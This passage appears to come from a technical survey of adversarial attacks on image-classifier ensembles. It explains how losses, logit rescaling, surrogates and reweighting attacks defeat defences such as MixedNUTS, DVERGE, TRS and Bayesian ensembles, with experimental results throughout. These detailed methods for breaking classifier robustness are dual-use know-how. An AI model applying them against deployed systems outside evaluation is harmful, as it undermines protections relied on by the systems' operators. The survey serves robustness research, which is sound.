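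For a single network, this rescaling leaves the predictions unchanged. For a mean-probability ensemble, the attacker has to divide the logits inside each member. Dividing by 10 in the two-member example gives A a margin of 2 and B a margin of −0.46, and B's gradient factor is then only 2.3 times A's. But rescaling the members can change the ensemble's predictions. Three members with margins of 10, −2 and −2 give the correct class a mean probability of 0.41, so the ensemble misclassifies the image. Dividing by 10 raises the mean to 0.54, which makes the prediction correct. The attacker can use the rescaled ensemble as a surrogate, an easier-to-attack version of the model, but must test every image on the original.

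The best divisor depends on the image. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, recompute it at every step from the gap $\Delta$ between the two largest logits. They multiply the logits by $t/\Delta$, so that the gap always becomes $t$, and choose $t$ to minimise the worst-case rounding error relative to the part of the gradient that matters most. That part is the one that closes the gap between the leading class and the runner-up. With two classes, its size before a successful attack is proportional to

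$$\frac{t}{1+e^t}$$

which is largest at $t \approx 1.28$. An earlier version of the method had set $t$ to 1 by trial and error. Yu and colleagues report that their loss produces stronger attacks than plain cross-entropy, the margin loss or AutoAttack's rescaled margin loss on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The analysis covers a single set of logits, so it deals with rounding and says nothing about an imbalance between members.

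Some recent results still depend on the loss the attack uses. In *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks without adversarial training, using images in which they had masked the pixels with the largest product of pixel value and gradient. They then attacked the networks with the self-tuning version of PGD at a limit of 8/255, once with cross-entropy and once with the rescaled margin loss.

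| Network and training | Robust accuracy, cross-entropy | Robust accuracy, rescaled margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, masking | 77.02% | 1.28% |
| EfficientNet-B0, masking | 68.28% | 0.20% |
| ResNet-18, masking and a penalty on the logits | 36.92% | 43.29% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 43.92% | 42.27% |

True robust accuracy is at most the lower figure in each row, so masking alone gave the first two networks almost no robustness. The adversarially trained network scores about the same under both losses.

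Zhang and colleagues conclude that masking mainly changes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and they stress that the finished network contains no mechanism for hiding gradients. Gradient masking can occur without one, since training alone can produce logits that saturate the softmax. The third row fits that explanation, because the cross-entropy attack became much more effective when a penalty discouraged large differences between logits. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the penalty also raised robust accuracy under the other loss from 1.28% to 43.29%, which a change of scale alone could not have done.

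## Does the lack of logits stop the Carlini-Wagner attack?

The lack of ensemble logits doesn't stop an attacker who has the weights, because they can compute every member's logits. The hard part is choosing the loss. Some losses always match the ensemble's decision but have almost no gradient in the members that the attack still has to fool, while others have a useful gradient in every member but can turn positive when the ensemble still classifies the input correctly.

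### Recovering a margin from probabilities

A mean-probability ensemble has $M$ sets of logits and one set of averaged probabilities, so nothing in its output fits the margin loss directly.

For a single network, having only the probabilities would not matter. The logarithm of a softmax probability is $\log p_i = z_i - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the last term is the same for every class, so it cancels:

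$$\log p_i - \log p_y = z_i - z_y$$

It is a mistake to skip the logarithm and give the attack probabilities as if they were logits. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) warn in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* that this in effect adds a second softmax, which can mask the gradient. For a single network with two classes, the margin loss should change by 1 for every unit of logit margin. If the loss is computed from probabilities instead, it changes at a rate of $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of either class. At a logit margin of 20, that rate is about $4\times10^{-9}$.

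For an ensemble, the same remedy gives the log-mean margin:

$$L = \max_{i\neq y} \log \bar p_i - \log \bar p_y$$

It is positive exactly when the ensemble is wrong. But the logarithm now acts on an average of $M$ softmax outputs, and it can't undo each softmax separately. With two classes, the gradient factor of member $m$ is

$$\frac{p^m_y(1-p^m_y)}{M\,\bar p_y(1-\bar p_y)}$$

Suppose members A and B both start with a margin of 20 for the correct class. The numerator and denominator of each member's factor are both tiny, but their ratio is 0.5. Under cross-entropy, each factor would be about $10^{-9}$. The two factors are equal only when the members are equally confident. If A's margin is 20 and B's is 15, A's factor is 0.007 and B's is 0.993.

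The cancellation fails once the attack has fooled B. With B at −4.6, as in the earlier example, $\bar p_y$ is 0.505 and the denominator is no longer small. A's factor drops to $4\times10^{-9}$. B's factor is 0.02, which is about 4.8 million times A's, the same ratio as under cross-entropy.

The loss value can mislead an evaluator at this stage. If the attack keeps pushing B until B's margin is −10, the log-mean margin rises to −0.00009. The attack then seems close to success, but it still has to lower the sum of the two margins by 10.

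### Other substitutes for the margin loss

Tramèr and colleagues recommend a consistent loss, one whose higher values always correspond to stronger attacks. With an inconsistent loss, an attack can fail even if it finds the highest value within the perturbation limit. The log-mean margin is an example of a consistent loss that is still hard to raise.

The margin between averaged probabilities, $\max_{i\neq y}\bar p_i - \bar p_y$, always has the same sign as the log-mean margin, but its gradient is much smaller at the start, about $2\times10^{-9}$ for each member when both members have a margin of 20. PGD ignores the gradient's size, so with two classes it would take the same steps under either loss in exact arithmetic. The Carlini-Wagner attack weighs the loss against the size of the perturbation, so its constant $c$ would have to be about 240 million times larger to have the same effect.

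Averaging the logits first weights every member by $1/M$, however confident it is, but the attack then works on a different classifier from the ensemble. Averaging logits corresponds to a geometric mean of the members' probabilities, whereas the ensemble takes an ordinary mean. With two classes, both means always pick the same class when there are two members, but their choices can differ when there are three. For example, if the margins are 2, 2 and −10, the average margin is −2, so the loss is positive, but the correct class has a mean probability of 0.59 and the ensemble is right.

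The attacker can also add up the members' margin losses. With two classes, this sum is the averaged-logit margin multiplied by $M$. With more classes, each member may move towards a different wrong class. Suppose the image is a cat, A gives "cat" 0.4 and "dog" 0.6, and B gives "cat" 0.4 and "frog" 0.6. Both members misclassify the image, but the ensemble still predicts "cat", which averages 0.4 while "dog" and "frog" average 0.3 each. The attacker can avoid this by choosing one target class for all members, because if every member ranks the target first, so does the average.

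Capping each member's loss, as the constant $\kappa$ does in the original attack, stops the attack from pushing a member that is already wrong. With the cap at zero, B's factor in the example is 0 and A's is 1, so the attack pushes only A. It keeps pushing until every member is wrong, which is more than the attacker needs, since the two-member ensemble changes its answer as soon as A's margin falls below 4.6.

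| Loss | Factors for A and B, both margins 20 | Factors after the attack has fooled B | Does success guarantee an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-mean margin | 0.5 and 0.5 | $4\times10^{-9}$ and 0.02 | Yes |
| Margin between averaged probabilities | $2\times10^{-9}$ each | $2\times10^{-9}$ and 0.01 | Yes |
| Margin of averaged logits | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Only with two members and two classes |
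| Sum of members' margin losses | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | Only with two members and two classes |
| The same sum, each capped at zero | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | Yes, if all members favour the same wrong class |

An attacker can use more than one loss. A reasonable approach is to search with averaged logits or the capped sum, test the real ensemble after every step, and keep the first image it misclassifies. If the search ends just short of a misclassification, the log-mean margin can guide the last few steps.

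### How much the choice matters in experiments

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compared three ways to attack several networks at once: averaging their logits, their probabilities or their separate cross-entropy losses. They used four normally trained classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each time they attacked three of the networks together and then tried the resulting images on the fourth. The limit was 16/255, and the attack ran for ten steps on each of 1,000 images. These are the success rates for the plain iterative attack, first on the attacked networks and then on the one left out:

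| Network left out | Averaged logits | Averaged probabilities | Averaged losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 99.7%, 72.1% | 95.1%, 62.7% | 93.8%, 63.1% |
| Inception-v4 | 99.8%, 61.0% | 95.5%, 52.4% | 93.9%, 50.2% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 99.5%, 54.4% | 97.1%, 46.9% | 96.2%, 45.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 99.6%, 43.5% | 99.9%, 41.0% | 98.2%, 40.1% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that averaging logits is consistently best, although in the last row averaging probabilities fooled three more images per thousand. On the attacked networks, averaging losses was always worst. We would expect this order from the gradient factors, since separate cross-entropies produce the greatest imbalance between members and averaged logits produce none. But they did not measure the imbalance, so this is only a plausible explanation.

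The differences on the attacked networks are at most six percentage points. An attack that differentiated through averaged probabilities still succeeded on at least 95% of images, so averaging the probabilities of ordinary networks does little by itself to stop such an attack. But the perturbation limit was twice the usual one for CIFAR-10, and nobody had trained these networks to resist attack. The choice of loss could matter more with a smaller limit.

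Däubener and Fischer (2022) found in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* that averaged logits don't always help. They studied networks with random weights, which average the softmax outputs of many draws of those weights. Two of the networks, a Bayesian neural network and an "infinite mixture" trained by maximum likelihood, had the same architecture and learned to classify Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Both often gave very confident predictions.

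Däubener and Fischer's basic attack used 100 draws and took one step along the gradient of the cross-entropy of the averaged probabilities. They then replaced this loss with the Carlini-Wagner loss on averaged logits. On the first 1,000 test images, the new loss made the attack more successful against the mixture but not against the Bayesian network.

Däubener and Fischer argue that a Bayesian network's output is by definition a probability, so using logits distorts the gradient. That can't be the whole explanation, because the mixture also averages probabilities. Another possible explanation is that the draws disagreed more in the mixture, where the standard deviation of the correct class's probability between draws was 0.047, compared with 0.019 for the Bayesian network. If the draws are about equally confident, their gradient factors are about equal too, and replacing probabilities with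 logits hardly changes the direction of the step. Nobody has tested this explanation, and a single-step attack is too weak to show how robust either network is.

### The error-correcting-code ensemble

Verma and Swami's ensemble, whose members output the digits of a codeword, had no ordinary logits either. If $z$ is the string of the members' raw outputs and $C_k$ the codeword for class $k$, the probability of class $k$ is

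$$p_k = \frac{\max(\sigma(z)\cdot C_k,\ 0)}{\sum_i \max(\sigma(z)\cdot C_i,\ 0)}$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that squashes each output into the range from −1 to 1. The version with 32 digits classified 89.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. It scored 57.4% under PGD at a limit of 0.031 (about 8/255) and 78% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues scored 47% and 8% in the same tests.

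Verma and Swami gave two reasons for thinking that the gradients were sound. They had changed only how the network encodes its output and otherwise used standard components. They also found that accuracy fell rapidly to nearly zero as the perturbation grew, which they took as crucial evidence against gradient masking.

Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same plot, because accuracy on MNIST was still almost 40% at a limit of 0.5. MNIST pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker with that limit can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier must give all of these grey images the same label, which is right for only about a tenth of the test set because its ten classes are of similar size. An accuracy of almost 40% therefore means that the attack missed adversarial examples that must exist. Verma and Swami had mentioned the grey image, but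 only to explain why accuracy dropped around that point.

The Carlini-Wagner results also suggest that the ensemble's resistance may be only apparent. In its original form, the attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image, so it should succeed on nearly every one. Yet on MNIST it failed on every image against the 16-digit version of the ensemble.

The trouble lay in the chain of sigmoid, logarithm, softmax and second logarithm between the members' outputs and the loss. Several things can go wrong along the way:

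- The squashing function saturates inside each member, much as a softmax does. If the function is tanh, a 32-bit computer rounds its value to exactly 1 once the raw output exceeds about 9, and the gradient vanishes.
- The codewords are orthogonal, so when the ensemble outputs one codeword exactly, its correlation with every other codeword is zero. The wrong classes then have a probability of zero, which has no finite logarithm.
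- A softmax applied to the logarithms of probabilities just gives back the same probabilities. The first logarithm and the softmax therefore cancel in exact arithmetic, and all they add is more opportunities for numerical error.

Without the sigmoid and the first logarithm, each class's score depends directly on the members' raw outputs. Tramèr and colleagues put these scores into the Carlini-Wagner margin loss and ran PGD. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the reported 57% to below 20% at the same limit of 0.031.

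To lower accuracy further, they targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, from five random starting points per class, and counted a success at any of the 100 steps. This more thorough search brought accuracy below 5%. The better loss had already removed most of the original robustness, and the search removed most of what remained.

They also attacked a single network by Pang and colleagues that has no logits in the usual sense. It assigns an image to whichever of ten fixed points is closest to the image's features. The original tests had used the negative distances as logits, which were near 0 for the winning class and near −200 for the others. Dividing them by a large constant, as in attacks on defensive distillation, lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. A loss that directly moved the features towards another class's point lowered it to less than 0.5%. Both attacks required only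 a usable gradient for the quantity that the classifier compares between classes, which need not be a logit.

### Classifiers that mix two models' probabilities

Averaging probabilities can also preserve real robustness, if one member already has it. Several papers combine an accurate but fragile classifier $g$ with an adversarially trained classifier $h$. Writing $p^g$ and $p^h$ for their probabilities, the mixed classifier outputs

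$$\log\left((1-\alpha)\,p^g_i + \alpha\,p^h_i\right)$$

for each class $i$. The logarithm is there so that attacks designed for logits work on it.

Bai and colleagues prove that the mixture can inherit robustness from $h$. Suppose $\alpha$ is at least a half and, everywhere within some distance of an image, $h$ gives its chosen class a probability at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ higher than any other. Then the mixture's prediction can't change within that distance. At worst, $g$ gives the chosen class a probability of 0 and a rival 1, which adds $1-\alpha$ to the rival's score in the mixture. But $h$ already puts the chosen class ahead by at least $\alpha \times (1-\alpha)/\alpha = 1-\alpha$, so the rival can't overtake it. With $\alpha = 0.9$, $h$ needs a lead of about 0.11. Mixing logits wouldn't give this guarantee, because $g$'s logits have no upper limit.

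The guarantee is only as good as the evidence about $h$. For most adversarially trained networks, no one has proved that the lead holds throughout the allowed distance, and researchers estimate the lead by attacking the network.

In experiments with a ten-step PGD attack on pairs of small networks, Bai and colleagues also found that mixing probabilities gave a better balance between clean and robust accuracy than mixing logits. *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) reports the same preference, and in three test cases its mixture halved the robust model's error on clean images while keeping 80% of that model's accuracy under attack. A ten-step attack could exaggerate the difference, since saturation makes averaged probabilities harder to attack, but the proof gives a separate reason to prefer them.

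Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, went further and deliberately changed how confident the two members are. They noticed that robust models are much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Their method exaggerates this difference, so that $h$ can overrule $g$ when $h$ is likely to be right and gives way when it isn't. It changes the members as follows:

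1. It replaces $g$'s probabilities with a 1 for its top class and a 0 for every other class.
2. It rescales $h$'s logits to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then shifts them and pushes small values towards zero.
3. It raises the results to a power, between 2.7 and 4 in the main experiments, and multiplies them by a constant before the softmax.

Both changes obstruct a gradient attack. Step 1 leaves $g$ with no gradient. The function in step 2 is nearly flat around zero. With the settings for CIFAR-10, step 3 can also increase the margin to 58, far above the value at which a 32-bit softmax rounds to 1.

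Bai and colleagues therefore adapted AutoAttack to their own defence. They built a surrogate that uses $g$'s ordinary softmax. For $h$, it gives 90% of the weight to the softmax of the original logits and 10% to the softmax of the transformed ones. The gradient-based attacks use the surrogate's gradient but succeed only if they fool the real classifier. Square Attack, which needs no gradient, runs directly on the real classifier.

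On CIFAR-100, a 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, this attack left robust accuracy at 41.80%. When the surrogate used only the transformed logits for $h$, robust accuracy was 42.97%, and Square Attack found 12 vulnerable images that the gradient attacks had missed. It found none when the surrogate also used the original logits. A second version of the attack computed the loss from the real classifier's output and used the surrogate only for the gradient. This version was slightly weaker, leaving robust accuracy at 41.91%.

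These figures are still upper bounds, and they come from the defence's inventors. However, the failure of a gradient-free attack to find anything more is a good sign, and the result is close to what the robust member achieves alone:

| Classifier on CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate member alone | 91.38% | 0.00% |
| Robust member alone | 75.22% | 42.67% |
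| MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |

The mixture is slightly less robust than its robust member, so averaging added no robustness. It raised clean accuracy by almost eight percentage points and reduced the robustness that came from adversarial training by less than one point.

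## Do the members share adversarial examples?

If different perturbations fool different members, an attack that fools one member leaves the others correct, and their probabilities outweigh its error in the average. Strauss and colleagues found some support for this argument on CIFAR-10. They computed an eight-step attack on one member of a ten-member ensemble, with perturbations limited to 0.02 (about 5/255). The attack reduced a single classifier to 11.9% accuracy, but the ensemble only fell from 84.5% to 52.3%.

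That experiment measures transfer between members. An attacker who knows every member can instead look for a joint adversarial example, a single perturbation that fools the ensemble as a whole. Joint examples can be common even if adversarial examples for one member rarely transfer to the others.

### A picture with two pixels

If an image has only two pixels, every perturbation can be drawn as a move on a flat map. Raising the first pixel's value moves the image east, and raising the second's moves it north. Suppose member A makes a mistake once the image has moved at least one unit east, and member B once it has moved at least one unit north. The shortest move that fools A is one unit east, and the shortest that fools B is one unit north. Neither example transfers to the other member, but moving one unit east and one unit north fools both.

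An $\ell_\infty$ limit applies to each pixel separately, so the allowed perturbations form a square around the original image. If the limit is one unit, the square's north-east corner fools both members, so the attacker needs no larger limit than for one member alone. Measured in a straight line, the joint perturbation is 1.41 times as long as the perturbation for one member.

The members' weak directions can also be at other angles to each other. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, calculated how much of an attack transfers between linear models. An attack of length $\eta$ on one model lowers another model's margin by $\eta\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between their weight vectors and the other model's weight vector has length 1. If both models are equally robust, the shortest perturbation that fools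 both is $1/\cos(\theta/2)$ times as long as the shortest that fools either one.

| Angle between weak directions | Share of the attack that transfers | Relative length of the joint perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 1.00 |
| 60° | 50% | 1.15 |
| 90° | 0% | 1.41 |
| 120° | −50% | 2.00 |
| 150° | −87% | 3.86 |
| 180° | −100% | None exists |

If two members have perpendicular weak directions, attacks don't transfer between them, but the perturbation needed to fool both is only 41% longer than for one. The protection is much stronger if the directions are nearly opposite, because fooling one member then makes the other more secure. Two members can have opposite weak directions, but three or more can't all be opposite to one another. If ten members have perpendicular directions, fooling six of them takes a perturbation about 2.4 times as long as fooling one. Real networks have curved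 boundaries and several wrong classes, so an attacker has more ways to fool them than this simple picture includes.

### Combining weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They began with Abbasi and Gagné's ensemble of specialists. For MNIST, it has one generalist, which chooses among all ten digits, and 20 specialists, which choose among subsets. For each digit, one specialist learns the digits that adversarial examples most often confuse with it, and another learns the rest. The ensemble accepts a digit if the generalist and every specialist trained on that digit all choose it. Otherwise it takes a majority vote, and low agreement is a sign that the image may be adversarial. Abbasi and Gagné assumed that an attacker couldn't fool the generalist and all the specialists at once.

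He et al. chose a random wrong digit as the target for each image and summed a logit-based penalty over all the members that can output that digit. The attack succeeded on every image, and all those members predicted the target digit. The average perturbation had length 2.50, 81.2% more than a single classifier required. In the 33 cases where the target was a digit that classifiers often confuse with the correct one, the average was 1.86, about 35% more than for a single classifier. The specialists therefore made the attack harder, but every image still had a shared adversarial example, with a perturbation that He et al. considered imperceptible.

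The second test was of feature squeezing, which compares a classifier's outputs on the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version. On MNIST, evading the combined system took an average perturbation of 4.76, compared with 3.86 for fooling the classifier on the reduced-colour images alone. On CIFAR-10, the combined system was easier to evade than this single component, requiring an average perturbation of 0.60 compared with 0.95.

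Warren He and colleagues also combined three detectors of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, rejecting an image if any detector flagged it. Fooling the unprotected classifier took an average perturbation of 0.11, and evading all three detectors as well took 0.18. They suggest that the combination added little because examples transfer between the detectors, but transfer was high only in some directions. Feinman and colleagues' detector missed over 90% of the examples made for either of the other two, while examples made for Feinman's detector evaded the others only 21% and 18% of the time. An attack on all three together still succeeded despite this low transfer.

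### The ensemble of Pang and colleagues

Pang and colleagues tried to create diversity during training. Tramèr and colleagues write the training loss as

$$-\alpha H(\bar p) \;-\; \beta V^2 \;-\; \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p^m_y$$

The last term is the sum of the members' ordinary cross-entropies. $H(\bar p)$ is the entropy of the averaged probabilities. It is larger when the ensemble spreads its probability more evenly, so the first term discourages extreme confidence. $V$ is the volume spanned by the members' scaled wrong-class vectors, so with two members $V^2$ is the diversity measure described earlier, $1-(u\cdot v)^2$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the terms. In the strongest version, with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=0.5$, the reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.4% at a limit of 0.01, about a third of the usual limit.

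Tramèr and colleagues noticed two oddities in the original results. At a limit of 0.02, the ensemble scored 30.4%, more than a leading adversarially trained model (27.8%), and Pang and colleagues had not commented on this. PGD had also been less effective than the basic iterative method, which differs only in starting at the original image instead of a random point nearby.

Both attacks took ten steps, each a tenth of the limit, so they could move a pixel value by at most the full limit. That is just enough to reach the edge of the allowed range from the original image, but not enough to reach the far edge from a starting point on the other side of the original value. This may explain why random starting points made PGD weaker.

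Tramèr and colleagues kept the same model and the same limit of 0.01, and strengthened the attack in stages.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 iterations | 20% |
| 250 iterations | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Boundary-following attack added | 5% |
| Boundary-following attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

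The boundary-following attack, by Brendel and colleagues, works in the opposite direction to PGD. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, well outside the limit, and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original image. The starting images here came from 20 steps of PGD at a limit of 0.15.

The original attack had not converged, so running it for longer would still have lowered the accuracy. Larger steps and longer runs removed almost four-fifths of the reported robustness without any change to the loss. Running the attack past 250 iterations did not lower the accuracy further, but the converged attack still missed adversarial examples for the remaining 10% of images. Finding these required new starting points or a different method.

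The training loss itself also has a weakness, because it makes members disagree about which wrong class comes second without requiring that different perturbations fool each one. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured transfer inside such an ensemble at a perturbation limit of 0.03 and found that 60% to 70% of the adversarial examples made for one member fooled another.

### A vote among members of different precision

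Sen and colleagues tried to make the members of an ensemble differ by varying their numerical precision. Their CIFAR-10 ensemble, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among three networks. One uses full precision. The other two represent intermediate values with two bits, which allows only four levels. Their weights have four bits in one network and two in the other.

The original code already replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, so Tramèr and colleagues only had to replace the vote. They averaged the three members' probabilities and ran 100 iterations of PGD on the cross-entropy of the average. The average doesn't always agree with the vote, but accuracy still fell to 1.5% at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

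The original evaluation reported 13.5% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.1. Any perturbation within 0.031 is also within 0.1, so the true accuracy at the larger limit can't be higher than at the smaller one. The original attack must therefore have missed many adversarial examples.

### Training members to have different weaknesses

Yang and colleagues tried to separate the weaknesses themselves. Their method, DVERGE, starts with ordinarily trained members and repeats the following steps:

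1. Take two training images, for example a truck and a cat.
2. Alter the truck slightly until a hidden layer of one member responds to it as it would to the cat. A person still sees a truck, but this member will probably answer "cat".
3. Train the other members to label the altered image "truck".

The members take turns producing the altered images. In an ensemble of three trained this way, only 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples made for one member fooled another. Yet Yang and colleagues call the ensemble's robustness to an attacker with full access "still quite low". They had expected this, because the method makes the members' weaknesses different but doesn't remove them. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) examined three-member ensembles trained with DVERGE, Pang's method and the later TRS, and found that no member was robust on its own.

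Yang and colleagues also combined DVERGE with adversarial training. Compared with adversarial training alone, this raised clean accuracy and resistance to transferred examples, but lowered robustness to larger perturbations when the attacker had full access. They suggest that the two aims compete for the same network capacity.

Another approach is to make the members' gradients point in different directions. *TRS* (2021) tested this on CIFAR-10 using only a penalty on similar gradients. The ensemble scored 56.1% against a single gradient step at a limit of 0.02, but 0% against 50-step attacks at a limit of 0.01. Gradients that are perpendicular at the original image may not be perpendicular a few steps away. The full TRS method also trains each member to be smooth, so that its gradient changes more slowly. In the same 50-step tests, it scored about 50% at 0.01 and 15% at 0.02.

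*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that lowering the members' Lipschitz constants, which cap how fast their outputs can change as their inputs change, makes each member more robust but also makes the members more alike. More adversarial examples then transfer between them, which limits the ensemble's robustness. The paper proposes a training method, LOTOS, to reduce this transfer, and reports better resistance to black-box attacks and random noise.

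### Reweighting the members during an attack

*MORA* (2022) argues that standard attacks overestimate the robustness of these ensembles because averaging softmax outputs obscures the gradient and the members' gradients interfere with one another. It proposes an attack that changes how much each member contributes to the gradient.

At every step, the attack weights each member by an estimate of how much the ensemble's margin would change if that member's margin changed. A member it has already fooled gets a weight of zero. The attack sums the members' logits with these weights and rescales the sum so that saturation doesn't make it vanishingly small. It then mixes in the ensemble's own output and computes the cross-entropy. In the earlier two-member example, the weighted part of this loss pushes only A, as the capped margin loss does. The attack doesn't have to fool most of the members, because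 one very confident member can outweigh two less certain ones.

The paper reports CIFAR-10 tests of ensembles that average probabilities, at a limit of 0.01. The last column gives results for the version of the attack that also tries several target classes.

| Training method | Members | Clean accuracy | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack | Reweighting attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 3 | 92.88% | 5.98% | 0.98% | 0.34% |
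| Pang and colleagues | 8 | 93.48% | 9.22% | 3.94% | 1.32% |
| Penalty on similar gradients | 3 | 89.41% | 8.13% | 0.85% | 0.51% |
| Penalty on similar gradients | 8 | 92.45% | 53.39% | 37.46% | 27.44% |
| DVERGE | 3 | 91.99% | 44.49% | 30.58% | 25.26% |
| DVERGE | 8 | 91.65% | 59.13% | 56.71% | 55.57% |
| TRS | 3 | 70.02% | 14.01% | 8.46% | 7.60% |
| TRS | 8 | 73.01% | 18.02% | 16.51% | 15.64% |

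The penalty on similar gradients in this table comes from *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*. The eight-member ensemble kept almost twice as much accuracy under 500 steps of PGD as under the reweighting attack. Pang's three-member ensemble did no better with a majority vote, which gave 0.64% accuracy.

The TRS figures are far below those in the original paper, but the attack explains only part of the gap. *MORA* used retrained versions of these ensembles, and the three-member one scored 19.71% even in the basic evaluation.

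The eight-member DVERGE ensemble lost little accuracy under the stronger attacks, so 55.57% may be close to its true accuracy at this small limit. Its members could have weaknesses different enough that joint examples need larger perturbations, as in the two-pixel picture. Another possible reason is that DVERGE trains each member on the other members' adversarial examples, which resembles adversarial training. These results don't distinguish between the two explanations. The protection doesn't extend far, because most of the ensembles had accuracy at or near 0% when the limit rose to 0.02, still well below the usual 8/255.

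### Measuring shared weaknesses directly

Low transfer is not unusual even among undefended networks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, ran PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 with a perturbation limit of 4/255. The perturbed images fooled that network every time, but they fooled three ordinary networks of other designs only 2.8% of the time on average. An ensemble of such networks would look diverse in a transfer test. Some recent defences still rely on this kind of test. For example, *CEAR* (2026) measures transfer by attacking one network at a time, though it also provides certificates.

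*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much models share adversarial examples. For a given image and a pool of $M$ models, the measure is the smallest number of perturbed versions of the image that together fool a chosen share of the pool, divided by $M$. If the chosen share is all of a 20-model pool, the value is 1/20 when one perturbed version fools every model and 1 when each model needs its own.

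Researchers compared three pools of MNIST classifiers. Classifiers in the first pool differed only in their starting weights, those in the second also differed in training data and procedure, and those in the third differed in architecture as well. An attacker needed the largest number of different perturbations to fool the third pool. The researchers then further trained 20 classifiers of the most varied kind on 240,000 digits labelled by a single teacher network. After this training, an attacker needed substantially fewer perturbations to fool 85% of the pool, although attacks on individual models succeeded about as often as before. Members can therefore acquire shared weaknesses from a common source of labels, and testing the models one at a time won't reveal that the weaknesses are shared.

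The search behind this measure attacks all the remaining models together, removes those it fools and repeats, so a weak joint attack makes the pool look more diverse than it is. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound.

### Attackers who see only one member

Diversity offers the most protection when the attacker has access to a single member and can't obtain or imitate the others. Such an attacker must rely on transfer, which methods like DVERGE reduce. Yang and colleagues also tested attackers who had no member and used ordinary ensembles as substitutes. They made 30 adversarial versions of each image, using three substitutes, several attacks and two losses, and counted an image as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 versions correctly. DVERGE did better than the earlier diversity methods in this test.

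Hsu and colleagues propose keeping several diverse, equally accurate models in reserve, rather than combining them, and switching to another when someone attacks the current one. They found every perturbation that fooled the best of a set of small decision trees and tried these perturbations on the other trees. The attack worked least well on the trees whose ordinary predictions differed most from the best tree's. This fits a bound they derive, under which two models' error rates on the attacked images can differ by no more than the share of those images on which the models disagree. Hsu and colleagues accept that an attacker could target several known models at once, but argue that this is demanding and that a single example that fools them all may not exist. Publishing more of the models also makes it easier to reconstruct the training data, which is another reason to keep them private.

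Secrecy helps less if the attacker can build good substitutes. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, finds that attacks computed jointly on several substitute models transfer better to convolutional networks, though less consistently to transformers. A shared type of defence can also make secrecy less useful. Wang and colleagues studied purifiers, which try to clean an image before it reaches the classifier. With the classifier held fixed, examples made against one purifier succeeded against others 80.4% of the time on average, at a perturbation limit of 4/255. An ensemble whose members all use purifiers could therefore be vulnerable to examples made against a public purifier.

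Even against transferred examples, an ensemble isn't always better than its members. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection, ensembles that voted, averaged probabilities or learned how to combine their members had an average balanced accuracy of 0.87 under such attacks. Some single models scored higher, including a small neural network and a set of boosted decision trees.

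## Does a vanishing average gradient make a Bayesian ensemble safe?

A vanishing average gradient doesn't make a Bayesian ensemble safe. Searches that don't use the gradient have found adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed. The first experiments that seemed to confirm the protection also contained errors that weakened the attacks. It is less clear whether the most carefully computed Bayesian ensembles are somewhat more robust than ordinary networks to small perturbations.

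### Averaging over plausible networks

Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights. Bayesian training keeps many. It starts with a prior, which assigns a plausibility to every weight setting $w$ before any data come in. It then multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability that a network with those weights gives to the labels in the training data $D$. The result is the posterior:

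$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$$

Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a neural network, so people draw $M$ weight settings from an approximation and average the networks' probabilities. A Bayesian neural network is therefore a mean-probability ensemble with an unusual way of choosing its members.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws ensemble members by moving through the space of weights so that, given enough time, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It is accurate but too slow for large networks. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior and draws members from that, which is faster but can be very inaccurate.

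### How the gradients cancel

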